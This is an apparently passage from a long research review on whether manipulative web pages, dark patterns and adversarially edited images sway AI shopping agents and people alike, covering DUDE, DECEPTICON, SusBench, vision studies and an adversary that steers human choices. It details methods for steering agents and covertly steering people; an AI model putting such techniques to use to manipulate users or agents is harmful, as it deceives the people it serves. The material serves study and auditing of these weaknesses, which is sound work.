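A safeguard can change what an agent does without changing the model inside it. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built one called DUDE, in which a second model, the evaluator, checks every click before the agent makes it. The evaluator uses the screenshot, the task and the position of the proposed click to judge whether the target is legitimate, useless or deceptive, and only clicks judged legitimate go ahead. Training rewards correct judgments, and the penalty for approving a deceptive click is ten times the basic penalty for rejecting a legitimate one. Another model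 then reviews the evaluator's remaining mistakes and writes guidance that is added to the evaluator's prompt.

The effect was clearest for an agent running on UI-TARS, which was deceived in 23.5% of tasks without DUDE. An evaluator also based on UI-TARS cut this to 1.5% and raised task success from 43.5% to 58%. With a smaller evaluator based on Qwen3-VL, the agent was never deceived, but its success rate dropped to 35.5%, probably because the evaluator blocked too many legitimate clicks. The other two agents were deceived in only 2% and 4% of tasks without DUDE, but they also completed fewer than one task in ten, so they may rarely have got far enough to be tricked.

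An earlier finding about the UI-TARS agent would still be true of the model under DUDE, but it would no longer predict what the whole system clicks. A new search would have to find features that influence both the agent and the evaluator, and these might differ from the earlier ones. For example, the evaluator could learn to treat pop-ups in general as deceptive, which would reduce clicks on honest pop-ups, and still miss a misleading claim on an ordinary product card. The published results cannot rule this out, because the test tasks came from the same benchmark as the training examples and covered the same four kinds of deception.

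Training the agent itself to ignore a known trick could have a similar result. A shopping agent still has to pick a product, and when one influence disappears, others can determine which one it picks. In ABxLab, nudges had a much larger effect on GPT-5 when the products did not differ in price or rating. An agent that learns to ignore countdown timers might likewise give more weight to a product's position or photo.

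### Results from late 2026

Recent models still differ widely. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) tested nine models in 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs, and Claude Opus was the only one that never bought it. If each model had an equal share of 684 runs, the other eight bought the deal about 42% of the time on average, and Opus's true rate on those pages would be below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. The overall figure of 37% would describe Opus poorly, and possibly several other models too.

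A model that avoids an obvious fake may still be influenced by presentation, and a result for Opus may not hold for other Claude models. Earlier in November, Manic (2026) had three Claude models choose from the same 20 products 1,980 times in *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog*, and the models never agreed on the top product.

Other figures suggest more agreement between agents. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026) reports a test by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in which at least one other agent chose the same product as a given agent 73% of the time. But shared choices are weak evidence of shared reliance. Two agents can pick the same air fryer for different reasons, or pick different ones even though a "best seller" label would make both more likely to choose any product that carried it. Finding out whether both agents rely on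 the label requires changing it and rerunning them.

Comparing studies from different years can't replace repeating the same test on a newer model. A "Sponsored" tag made the three 2025 models that Allouah and colleagues tested slightly less likely to choose a product, while sponsored placement in *CAVEAT* often led GPT-5.6 away from the best product. The newer model may be more susceptible to advertising, or placement may have more effect than a tag. Testing GPT-5.6 on the older study's pages would help show which explanation is right.

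### How often to repeat an audit

There is too little evidence to say how long a finding lasts. *Visual Persuasion* tested GPT-5.2 and *CAVEAT* tested GPT-5.6, and both papers appeared in 2026, so an annual audit could easily miss several versions. It makes more sense to repeat the tests whenever the model, the scaffold, the standing instructions or a safeguard changes. A company can change a closed agent without announcing it, so an auditor should also run a small check regularly, perhaps monthly.

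An auditor can check whether the patterns hold for a later version by using a fixed set of pages with features that earlier tests confirmed. If a feature gave an item a 75% win rate with the old version, detecting a fall to 50% with the usual 80% power takes about 58 trials on each version. If the win rate was 60%, it takes about 387 trials on each. The auditor can reuse the old version's trials if the pages and settings are the same. If none of ten features has changed, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have, so the auditor should retest any change before reporting it.

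Retesting a fixed set of features can show that old effects have faded, but it can't detect new ones. It also makes new versions look harder to manipulate than they are. The features were chosen because they swayed the old model, so they will tend to have weaker effects on any other model, even one that is just as easy to manipulate in other ways. After a major release, or when several old effects have changed, the auditor needs to run a new search on the new model and test both sets of winning pages on both versions before the company withdraws the old one.

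## Do image changes made for models affect human perception?

An edit that sways models from several companies may still not affect people. Vision researchers have studied a simpler version of this question by changing photos to mislead image classifiers, showing the photos to people and recording what they report seeing. Because participants name objects rather than choose products, these experiments can show whether models and people respond to the same changes, but not whether a hotel photo edited to sway an agent would also attract guests.

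### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people on photos from three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They looked for changes that might work on people by finding ones that fooled ten networks at once. They also blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does away from the centre of its gaze. The changes altered colour values by up to 32 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, or up to 40 in one condition. They were noticeable but generally did not mislead people who had time to look. In the experiment, each photo appeared for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing noise patterns. The participant then pressed a button to choose one of two categories.

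People made more mistakes on the changed photos than on the originals, but this could be because the changes degraded the photos. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to each photo. The flipped pattern adds the same amount of noise but no longer lines up with the objects, and it almost never fooled the networks. People made more mistakes with the original pattern than with the flipped one, although the difference was borderline for spiders and snakes.

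That control doesn't rule out the possibility that a pattern lined up with the photo might cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. The condition with changes of up to 40 levels addresses this by offering only wrong answers. For example, participants might see an aeroplane changed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Making the aeroplane harder to recognise would not by itself favour "dog", yet for all three pairs people chose the targeted category in significantly more than half of the trials. The changes therefore pushed people towards the targeted category as well as making the photos harder to recognise.

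### Unlimited viewing time

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels. They showed people two nearly identical versions of one photo and kept both on the screen until the person chose one. Each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants.

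In one of these experiments, participants compared two versions of a photo, such as an omelette changed towards "cat" and the same omelette changed towards "truck". In some blocks of trials, they were asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. This is a good control for image quality, because someone who always picked the sharper or less distorted version would give the same answer to both questions and score 50% overall.

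In all three experiments, people favoured the version the networks favoured, by an average of about 3 to 7 percentage points above chance. With a change of 2 levels in the omelette-style experiment, people chose that version 52% of the time, while a network that was not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. On the utility scale introduced earlier, those rates correspond to gaps of 0.08 and 1.76, so the effect on the network was about 22 times as large. Telling 52% from 50% with the usual 80% power takes about 4,900 trials, so a small study would probably have missed the effect on people.

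The changes mattered because the two versions were otherwise almost identical. When people had to name a single photo, they made few errors even with changes of 16 levels.

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. They doubt that a network's resemblance to the brain explains this, because changes made with transformers, which are less like the visual system than older designs, worked at least as well. But across images, the effect on people correlated only weakly with the effect on a separate network (0.13 to 0.29), so knowing which photos swayed the network gives little idea of which ones swayed people.

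### Adversarial training

The effects on people are much larger when the changes come from networks that have had adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce its average loss on the training photos. Adversarial training, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulate it, reduces the loss on the worst permitted version of each photo:

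minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here x is a photo, y is its correct label, δ is the change made to the photo, and ε is the limit on the size of that change. In practice, the program repeatedly attacks the current network and trains it on the attacked photos with their correct labels. This reduces the network's reliance on non-robust features, which a tiny change can reverse.

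Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared image changes made with an ordinary ResNet50 and with three adversarially trained versions of it. The 119 participants saw each photo for 200 milliseconds, then chose from nine kinds of animal. The researchers measured the size of a change by its pixel budget, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

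Changes made with the ordinary network hardly affected people. With the best of the adversarially trained networks, at a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers did not match the original animal. When the target was a particular animal, people reported that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photo of the target animal within the same budget had no such effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people's answers differed from the original animal.

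A budget of 30 is small compared with the difference between two ordinary photos, which is typically about 130, and random noise within that budget doesn't stop people recognising objects. But a change of that size, spread evenly over the image, amounts to about 20 levels per colour value, more than the largest change in the experiments without a time limit. The search can also concentrate the change where it matters most, which may be enough to draw recognisable parts of a bird into a photo of a dog. If so, people who answer "bird" are partly describing what is there. The same problem arises when a winning house photo has gained a swimming pool.

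*L-WISE*, a follow-up by Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), used an adversarially trained network to make photos easier to recognise. The network's changes raised people's accuracy at naming animals, while standard methods of improving light and contrast did not, even though they altered the photos more. The researchers then taught beginners to identify moths, skin lesions and tissue samples, using enhanced photos and starting with easy ones. On unaltered photos, these beginners' accuracy above chance was 33% to 72% higher than that of people trained on ordinary photos.

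This is better evidence of shared features than a misnamed dog, because people could also apply what they learned to normal images. For one moth species, the network enlarged the distinctive wing spots, which a person can see and name. However, the choice of easy photos also contributed to the training, so the gain does not measure the effect of the enhancements alone.

### Images that make models disagree

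Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. On ordinary photos, it might agree with people almost every time. To expose hidden differences of this kind, they search for images on which two models disagree. In its simplest form, the search maximises

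min( probability of "7" according to model A, probability of "3" according to model B )

The score is high only if A confidently classifies the image as a 7 and B confidently classifies it as a 3. Nobody has to decide the correct answer in advance. A person who answers either "7" or "3" contradicts one of the two classifications.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues applied this method to four leading adversarially trained classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026). Their search adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, the image generator behind the bee and traffic-light example, so the images contained object-like forms instead of noise. They made 1,008 images that pairs of classifiers assigned to different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two categories with no time limit, and ten people judged each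 image.

| Used to predict a person's answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A classifier that the image was built to set against another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| One of the same four classifiers, on images built for other pairs | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| One of 17 other adversarially trained classifiers | 60.7% to 73.2% |
| Another participant | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the other nine participants | About 86% |

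In the first row, the two classifiers always disagree, so every answer matches exactly one of them and their average agreement with people has to be 50%. But individual classifiers could still have scored far from 50%. If one of the four had matched people 86% of the time, the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed with simulated participants that a classifier with human-like judgment would have stood out this way. None did, even on images that all ten people put in the same category.

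The first row also exaggerates how far the classifiers differ from people in general, because the search looked for images that at least one of the pair would get wrong. The 17 classifiers not used in the search give a fairer estimate. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, 14 percentage points less than people agreed with one another. More robust classifiers did not agree with people noticeably more often. These figures apply only to strange images, since the classifiers and people would agree far more often on ordinary photos.

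### How both results can be true

Moving people is an easier test than predicting which of two rival models they will agree with. Suppose that people and two models, A and B, each decide between "bird" and "dog" by adding up two features, with a positive total meaning "bird":

people = s + h

model A = s + a

model B = s + b

All three use s, which might be the shape of the animal. The other features, h, a and b, are each used by only one of them.

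A search that pushes model A towards "bird" as efficiently as possible will raise s and a equally. If each rises by 1, A's total rises by 2 and people's total rises by 1, because the change in a doesn't affect them. People move in the intended direction, but they would need twice the change to move as far as A. Gaziv and colleagues found a similar ratio when they compared people with a second network of the same kind, although this doesn't show that real networks work like the example.

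Now suppose the search has to make A answer "bird" and B answer "dog". Raising s helps with A but hurts equally with B, so the search raises a and lowers b instead. It doesn't push s in either direction, so s varies from image to image. People still judge by s and h, so they can agree with one another but agree with A only half of the time. A third model that uses s and a feature of its own will agree with people more often than chance but less often than people agree with one another, as the 17 other classifiers did.

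Partial overlap therefore accounts for both results. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues found independent evidence of this overlap in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They started from noise and altered it until a network's internal activations matched those for a real photo. People usually could not recognise images matched to a late layer of an ordinary network. They recognised images matched to adversarially trained networks more often, but still less often than ordinary photos.

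Reznik and colleagues add that adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to real photos, so the boundaries between categories can fall anywhere further out. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers by allowing image changes ten times as large as the limit used to train their best network. The networks also differed between the two experiments. The four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues set against one another were trained with a limit on the change to each colour value, while Gaziv and colleagues mainly used networks trained with a limit on the total change. Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained with the per-value limit were less effective at steering people. Running both tests on the same networks would show how much this difference matters.

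### Shared effects and shared features

People can also agree with a model because of the answer choices they are given. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects. When people chose between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's 74% of the time.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, repeated the test on ten of the patterns with four possible answers. With random alternatives, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared an obvious feature of the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance. People had been using colour and shape to rule out the unsuitable random alternatives. For example, the network labelled an orange curve as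 a volcano with more than 99% confidence, out of a thousand categories. In the harder test, people had to choose between a volcano, a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

The same mistake is easy to make with web pages. Suppose an agent and a group of shoppers both prefer hotel photos with amber light. The agent might respond to the yellow tint, while the shoppers respond to the lit lamps, which make the lobby look welcoming. It would then be wrong to conclude that the agent prefers a welcoming lobby, even though it prefers the same photos as the shoppers.

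An auditor can separate the two explanations by using photos for which they predict different choices, as Golan and colleagues do with models. One photo could show an unlit lobby with a yellow tint, and the other the same lobby with its lamps on and the tint removed. If the agent picks the first and people pick the second, the agent and people based their original preference on different features. If both pick the second, the tint alone does not explain the agent's choice, but something else might, such as the brightness of the lamps.

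Models can help choose which images to show people, but they can't replace testing on people. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated images of digits that lay between two categories for one network or made two networks disagree, and collected answers from 246 people. People also disagreed about more than half of the images. But one network's uncertainty about an image had a correlation of only 0.08 with how much people disagreed about it. The correlation rose to 0.74 after further training on people's answers.

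## Do pages that steer agents also steer people?

The vision experiments asked people what they saw, but a web page is designed to influence what they choose. Some researchers have asked people to choose between photos that a search had optimised for models, to test whether what the search finds also works on people. Others have tried dark patterns, which designers made for people, on agents to test whether agents share people's weaknesses.

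### Photos optimised for models, shown to people

Cherep and colleagues recruited 154 people online to judge the photos from *Visual Persuasion*. In the first experiment, 64 people each made 30 choices between original photos, photos after a single edit, and photos from the end of a search. The table compares their choices with the averages for the nine models.

| Method | Who chose | Original | After one edit | After the search |
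|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTextGrad | People | 30% | 62% | 62% |
| | Models | 30% | 57% | 67% |
| VisualFeedbackDescent | People | 30% | 56% | 68% |
| | Models | 28% | 53% | 73% |
| CVPO | People | 29% | 59% | 66% |
| | Models | 28% | 55% | 70% |

People rejected the originals about as often as the models did. People's preference may even have been stronger, because the analysis kept all of their answers but dropped the pairs on which a model changed its answer when the order of the pair changed.

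This is good evidence of shared preferences, but the search on the judge model accounts for only part of the rise among people. Most of that rise, between 26 and 32 percentage points, came from the single edit, before the judge had made any choices, so the image editor could evidently already make photos more appealing to people. The rest of the search added 13 points for VisualFeedbackDescent and 7.5 for CVPO, though the CVPO gain just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). VisualTextGrad, which never used the judge's choices to reject a photo, added nothing. So the judge's choices probably did select for some things people like.

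The size of the effect varied with the task. People chose the original photos of job candidates 14% to 19% of the time and the final ones 68% to 73%. For products, people chose the originals 35% to 42% of the time, and VisualTextGrad's final photos were not significantly more popular than the originals. As with models, some of these preferences may be sensible responses to added amenities.

In the second experiment, 50 people each made 32 choices between the final photos from different methods. Here people and models parted ways.

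| Final photos from | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| CVPO | 70% | 52% |
| VisualFeedbackDescent | 60% | 48% |
| VisualTextGrad | 19% | 51% |

None of the differences among people was statistically significant. Cherep and colleagues warn that the study was too small to detect small differences, but it was easily large enough to detect a preference like the models'. For example, people chose VisualTextGrad's hotel photos 53% of the time, with a standard error of about 3 points, which rules out a true rate near 19%.

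The example of shared and private features in the previous section would produce this pattern. The original and edited photos differ in features that people and models both respond to, so both prefer the edited ones. The final photos have all had those improvements, so the remaining differences are more likely to be ones that only models respond to. One might be colour, since the methods tended towards different palettes for hotels. Another might be editing artefacts, because VisualTextGrad passed every photo through the image editor 30 times, and this may have left traces that people overlook but that make models less likely to choose a photo.

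The results of the two experiments are not entirely consistent. In the first, people thought the search had improved VisualFeedbackDescent's photos but not VisualTextGrad's, so people in the second should have preferred VisualFeedbackDescent's. Instead, they chose VisualFeedbackDescent's photos slightly less often than VisualTextGrad's. Different people took part in each experiment, and chance could explain a discrepancy of this size.

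Auditors therefore can't use human reviewers in place of models. A reviewer could probably guess that an agent would prefer the edited hotel to the original, but would have no idea which of two edited hotels it would pick, even when nine models from several companies largely agree on the choice.

### Dark patterns made for people, tried on agents

Cuvin and colleagues made the largest comparison in the other direction. They gave each agent ten attempts at each of the 700 tasks in *DECEPTICON*, on both the generated sites and the copies of real ones. They also recruited 200 people online, who had the same instructions and didn't know the study was about dark patterns. These participants completed 600 tasks on the generated sites and 1,000 on the copies, usually in under two minutes per task.

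The six main agents fell for 60% to 79% of the dark patterns on the generated sites, while people fell for 31%. On the real sites, the agents fell for 55% to 71% and people for 33%. The next table breaks down the results for the generated sites, with an average over the six agents.

| Kind of dark pattern | Agents | People | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | 85.6% | 17.7% | 67.9 |
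| Obstruction | 94.2% | 44.0% | 50.2 |
| Urgency | 69.4% | 22.7% | 46.7 |
| Misdirection | 55.1% | 23.3% | 31.8 |
| Forced action | 62.4% | 33.8% | 28.6 |
| Sneaking | 70.5% | 54.5% | 16.0 |

Agents differed from people in which patterns worked best on them, as well as in how easily they were swayed. Social proof was the least effective category on people but the second most effective on agents. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.14, where 1 would mean that the categories ranked in the same order for both, although six categories are too few for a precise figure. Designers refined these patterns on people, but a pattern's effect on people is a weak predictor of its effect on these agents.

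Warnings helped, but in one test, warned agents still fell for dark patterns more often than people who had received no warning. Cuvin and colleagues told four agents which kind of dark pattern the page contained and how to avoid it, and the agents fell for it in 39% to 50% of attempts.

### Are more capable models easier to trick?

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that dark patterns work better on more capable models. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, about 40% of the patterns worked on the smallest and 74% on the largest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from about 38% with 256 reasoning tokens to 71% with 16,384. For OpenAI's o3, it rose only from 67% with low reasoning effort to 70% with high effort.

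A less alarming explanation for much of this is that weak agents often get lost before they reach the manipulative pattern. The smallest Qwen model reached the user's goal in 12% of attempts, so in at least 44% of them it neither succeeded nor fell for the pattern. Cuvin and colleagues also reported failure rates for six other open models. UI-TARS fell for 23% of the patterns and failed 65% of the time, while GLM-4.5V fell for 65% and failed 10% of the time. If a failure means that the agent neither reached the goal nor fell for the pattern, then UI-TARS fell for the pattern in 67% of its remaining attempts and GLM-4.5V in 72%. The figure is between 67% and 78% for all six models, so most of the apparent difference in susceptibility comes from differences in basic competence.

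The results for longer reasoning are harder to dismiss. When Gemini's limit rose from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, it fell for more patterns (58% to 71%) and reached the user's goal less often (38.5% to 27%). If it had fallen for more patterns only because it was getting further through the site, it should have reached the goal more often. This fits the earlier case in which the same model reasoned its way to buying an air fryer from a pop-up, but the results cover only one model at two settings.

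### A benchmark on which agents match people

*SusBench*, by contrast, found no overall statistical difference between people and agents in how often they avoided dark patterns. Its 29 participants avoided 67.5% of them, and its five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. With roughly 300 trials for all participants combined and roughly 300 for each agent, the study could have missed a gap of a few percentage points, but not one of 40.

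People fell for 31% of the patterns in one study and 32.5% in the other, so the conflict between the studies comes from the agents' results. Some categories in the two benchmarks are similar enough to compare, and the table shows how often agents and people fell for the patterns in each.

| Kind of dark pattern | *DECEPTICON*: agents | People | *SusBench*: agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking, or pre-ticked extras | 50–86% | 55% | 63–87% | 56% |
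| Social proof | 60–94% | 18% | 6–7% | 9% |
| Forced action | 46–72% | 34% | 8–17% | 8% |
| All kinds | 60–79% | 31% | 32–38% | 33% |

The benchmarks have similar results for extras that a site adds unless the buyer objects, which most agents and more than half of people fail to reject. Their results for social proof conflict completely.

*SusBench* also shows that how closely an agent's behavior matches people's depends on its input. Agents that saw only screenshots avoided 66% of pop-up advertisements, compared with 86% for people and at least 93% for agents built on Browser Use. Some of the pop-ups had a close button that was hard to see, but Browser Use also reads the HTML and drew a box around the button. The extra information seems to have hurt with disguised advertisements. Browser Use sometimes boxed the fake button without the small "Advertisement" label above it. Agents built on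 Browser Use avoided 45% to 69% of the disguised advertisements, compared with 84% for the screenshot agents and 60% for people.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

If an agent's attempts had shaped the pages Cuvin and colleagues made, the pages might fool agents but not necessarily people, and the gap between agents and people would result partly from how the designs were selected.

The single round of generation described earlier rules this out, but some selection could still have happened when human reviewers cut 1,990 candidate tasks to 600. They checked that each pattern worked as intended and that the task was solvable and not redundant. If they took an agent's failure as a sign that a pattern worked, they would have favoured pages that fool agents.

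The real sites provide a better test because no model designed their dark patterns. The average gap between agents and people was 40 points on the generated sites and 33 on the real ones, but the real sites' different mix of patterns can account for this drop. Sneaking, which produced the smallest gap, made up 45 of the 100 tasks on the real sites, and social proof made up only six. With this mix, the overall gap would have been 28 points if each kind of pattern had produced the same gap as on the generated sites. The actual gap was larger, so selection for pages that fool agents is unlikely to explain much.

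Both benchmarks tested OpenAI's computer-use model and Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's computer-use tool. *SusBench* leaves out trials in which an agent never responded to the pattern, and these two agents failed many of the tasks in a set of 60 from *DECEPTICON*. When those failures are excluded, the agents fell for 68% and 64% of the patterns in *DECEPTICON*, compared with 36% and 38% in *SusBench*. With the failures included, their *DECEPTICON* rates were 42% and 47%. The same agents were therefore nearly twice as easy to trick on *DECEPTICON*'s pages as on *SusBench*'s.

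The mix of patterns explains part of this, because *SusBench* has no category for urgency or obstruction. Without those two categories and social proof, the gap between GPT-5 and people in *DECEPTICON* would fall from 40 points to 23. The remaining gap is still substantial, and this comparison leaves out social proof, where the disagreement is greatest.

A more promising explanation is that the patterns push agents towards different things. The *SusBench* example of social proof is a free trial offered with a made-up claim about popularity and a "No, thanks" button. An agent sent to buy a jacket has no reason to want the trial. Cuvin and colleagues had their generator steer the agent towards failing the task itself, and their examples include notices about how many people are viewing a product. If the task is to buy the best air fryer, popularity looks like relevant evidence. Agents may be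 good at refusing distractions and bad at doubting claims that bear on their instructions, while people have learned to discount both. Li and colleagues, who tested agents with misleading charts, similarly distinguish altering the evidence on a page from altering its buttons and steps.

*DECEPTICON* gives some evidence that agents take a page's claims at face value. Warning agents that a page used social proof cut its effect to less than half of what it had been, and warning them about urgency cut that effect to less than a fifth. But the warnings also told agents to pick an item without such a claim, which they could do without doubting the claims.

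A third study fits less well. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents on 16 dark patterns, each on its own purpose-built site. All six avoided the social proof, scarcity and urgency patterns, even though the scarcity claims were attached to products the agent could choose. The agents rarely showed signs of noticing the manipulation. GPT-4o, for instance, avoided an emotional appeal because it was "selecting the first item with a reasonable price". An agent that picks the first acceptable product will avoid any trick attached to a later one, so these results may reflect where the claims appeared. A direct test would put the same claim on the same page, once beside a product the agent is considering and once beside an unrelated offer.

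All of these comparisons are also becoming dated. The newest leading commercial model in the two benchmarks was GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Tang and colleagues used older models. Results for newer models are mixed. In *CAVEAT*, scarcity and social-proof messages almost never swayed GPT-5.6, but sponsored placement often did, and misleading charts still sharply reduced a related model's success. These results show that newer models remain open to some kinds of manipulation, but they cover only agents, so they don't show whether people would do better on the same pages.

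### People watching an agent

Tang and colleagues also studied people supervising an agent, which matters if a page can steer both. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other eight. Participants could skip a task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. The researchers chose Operator because it had done best, avoiding 11 of the 16 patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

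Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided 72% of the patterns when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent. Avoidance rose in ten tasks, stayed the same in four and fell in two, so the paper's figure of 14 improved tasks includes the four ties. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition. Some of the gain came from caution, because participants often abandoned a task when the agent did something unexpected.

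The five tasks on which Operator had stopped to ask for confirmation are the most informative. They involved defaults, trick questions, demands for personal data, forced registration and hidden information. Supervisors avoided the pattern in 54% of these cases on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Even so, when Operator asked for confirmation, it often passed the decision to someone susceptible to the same trick. With forced registration, supervisors did worse than people working alone (25% against 40%).

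Supervision also narrowed people's attention. While supervising an agent, they reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. One participant said of the agent's choice of product, "I did not even see other ones." A supervisor who doesn't see the other products can't tell when a page has steered the agent past better ones.

People and agents often failed on the same patterns for different reasons. People skimmed, or gave their details because websites usually ask for them. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 noticed a pre-ticked box for sharing information but left it ticked because the task didn't require changing it. When a site slipped an extra item into the cart, Claude 3.7 saw the duplicate and checked out anyway, while 70% of people working alone avoided paying for it. People and agents can therefore have different weaknesses even when their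 success rates are equal, as in *SusBench*. A clearer label might help a person who skims, but an agent that has read the label and carried on needs a different instruction.

### Searching for what sways people

None of these studies searched for pages that sway people and then tried them on agents, so it is hard to say how much of what a search finds is specific to the agents or people it targets. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed how a search on people could work, using much simpler choices.

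In their main experiment, people chose between two squares 100 times, and each choice earned either a smiley face worth a cent or a sad face. The program had to make them favour one square, the target. Before each choice, it decided which squares would pay, but it had to give both squares exactly 25 rewards over the whole game. Like an identity constraint, this rule stopped the program from succeeding by simply making one option better.

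Training such a program directly on people would take far too many choices. Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a small recurrent network on the choices of 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. Training minimised

− sum over people and trials of log( probability the network gave to the person's actual choice )

so the network learned to predict what a person would do next, given their choices and rewards so far. A second program, the adversary, then played against this network many times and learned by trial and error which schedule of rewards produced the most choices of the target. Finally, the adversary played against 157 new people. It used the network to keep track of each person's likely next move.

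People chose the target square 70% of the time, even though both squares had rewards equally often. The adversary had learned to place the target's rewards where people would find them and to use up the other square's rewards on trials when people were unlikely to choose it, so people saw mostly the target's rewards.

The same approach worked in two other games. In one, people pressed a key for a common symbol and held back for a rare one. Reordering the symbols raised their errors from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 trials. In the other, people decided how much money to entrust to a partner. One adversary learned to win their trust early and exploit it later. Another learned to make the two players' earnings more equal, so the method can also be used for harmless goals.

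Dezfouli and colleagues built another adversary for Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. Each adversary worked well on the chooser it was built for but poorly on the other.

| Adversary built for | Played against | Chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 73.4% |
| People | Q-learning | 55.2% |
| People | Network trained on people | 76.4% |
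| Q-learning | Network trained on people | 58.1% |

The share that carried over, measured above the 50% baseline as for transfer between models, is 22% in one direction and 31% in the other. Q-learning is far simpler than a web agent and learned nothing from human writing or photos, so agents might well have more in common with people than Q-learning does. But the result shows that two decision-makers can do the same task and be equally easy to steer without being steerable in the same way.

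### What a direct test would need

A similar experiment on web pages would have four steps:

1. Show people many randomly edited pages and record what they choose.
2. Train a model to predict those choices, and check its predictions on new people and new products.
3. Run the same search twice, with the same proposer and permitted edits, once using the agent as judge and once using the model of people.
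4. Try both sets of winning pages on the agent and on people who took no part in the earlier steps.

The share carried over to people would be the gain from pages found by searching against the agent, divided by the gain from pages found by searching against the model of people. *Visual Persuasion* reports only the first gain, so its results can't show how close an edited photo that wins 66% of people's choices is to the best possible. A third search that accepted edits by coin toss would show how much of the effect on people came from the proposer and image editor alone.

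The model of people would be the weak point. It learns from ordinary pages, but the search leads to unusual ones, where the model's predictions are likely to be worse. Even in the game with two squares, the adversary did better against the network (76.4%) than against real people (70%), and web pages can differ from the training examples in many more ways. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest repeating the process, retraining the model each time on people's responses to the latest designs.

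The experiment would also need many participants. Distinguishing a 68% choice rate from a 62% rate with the usual 80% power requires about 990 choices for each set of pages, and more if the same people or products appear repeatedly. The first human experiment in *Visual Persuasion* spread 1,920 choices across three methods, three stages and four tasks.

Ethics also limits what researchers can test on people. Participants who know that a page is trying to manipulate them may behave differently, so researchers usually have to hide the purpose until the end. *SusBench* presented itself as a simulated shopping study, excluded extreme shaming language, and explained the dark patterns to participants afterwards. Dezfouli and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee, and their participants played for cents. Running a search on people's choices calls for more caution than either study, because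 it produces a tool for finding what sways people that someone could use outside the experiment. Researchers could limit the harm by offering equally good products, providing the money themselves, and keeping the optimised pages private. Such tools could also help detect manipulation. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues replace the network that models people with one small enough to inspect, and propose an audit for reward schedules that covertly steer users.

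*SusBench* suggests testing manipulative designs on agents before exposing people to them. This would spare participants, but it relies on agents responding as people do, which is what the experiment is meant to test. The agents matched a group with a median age of 25, most of them well educated and all of them regular online shoppers. Earlier studies found that older and less educated people are more susceptible to some dark patterns. There is therefore least evidence that agents can stand in for the people an audit most needs to protect.
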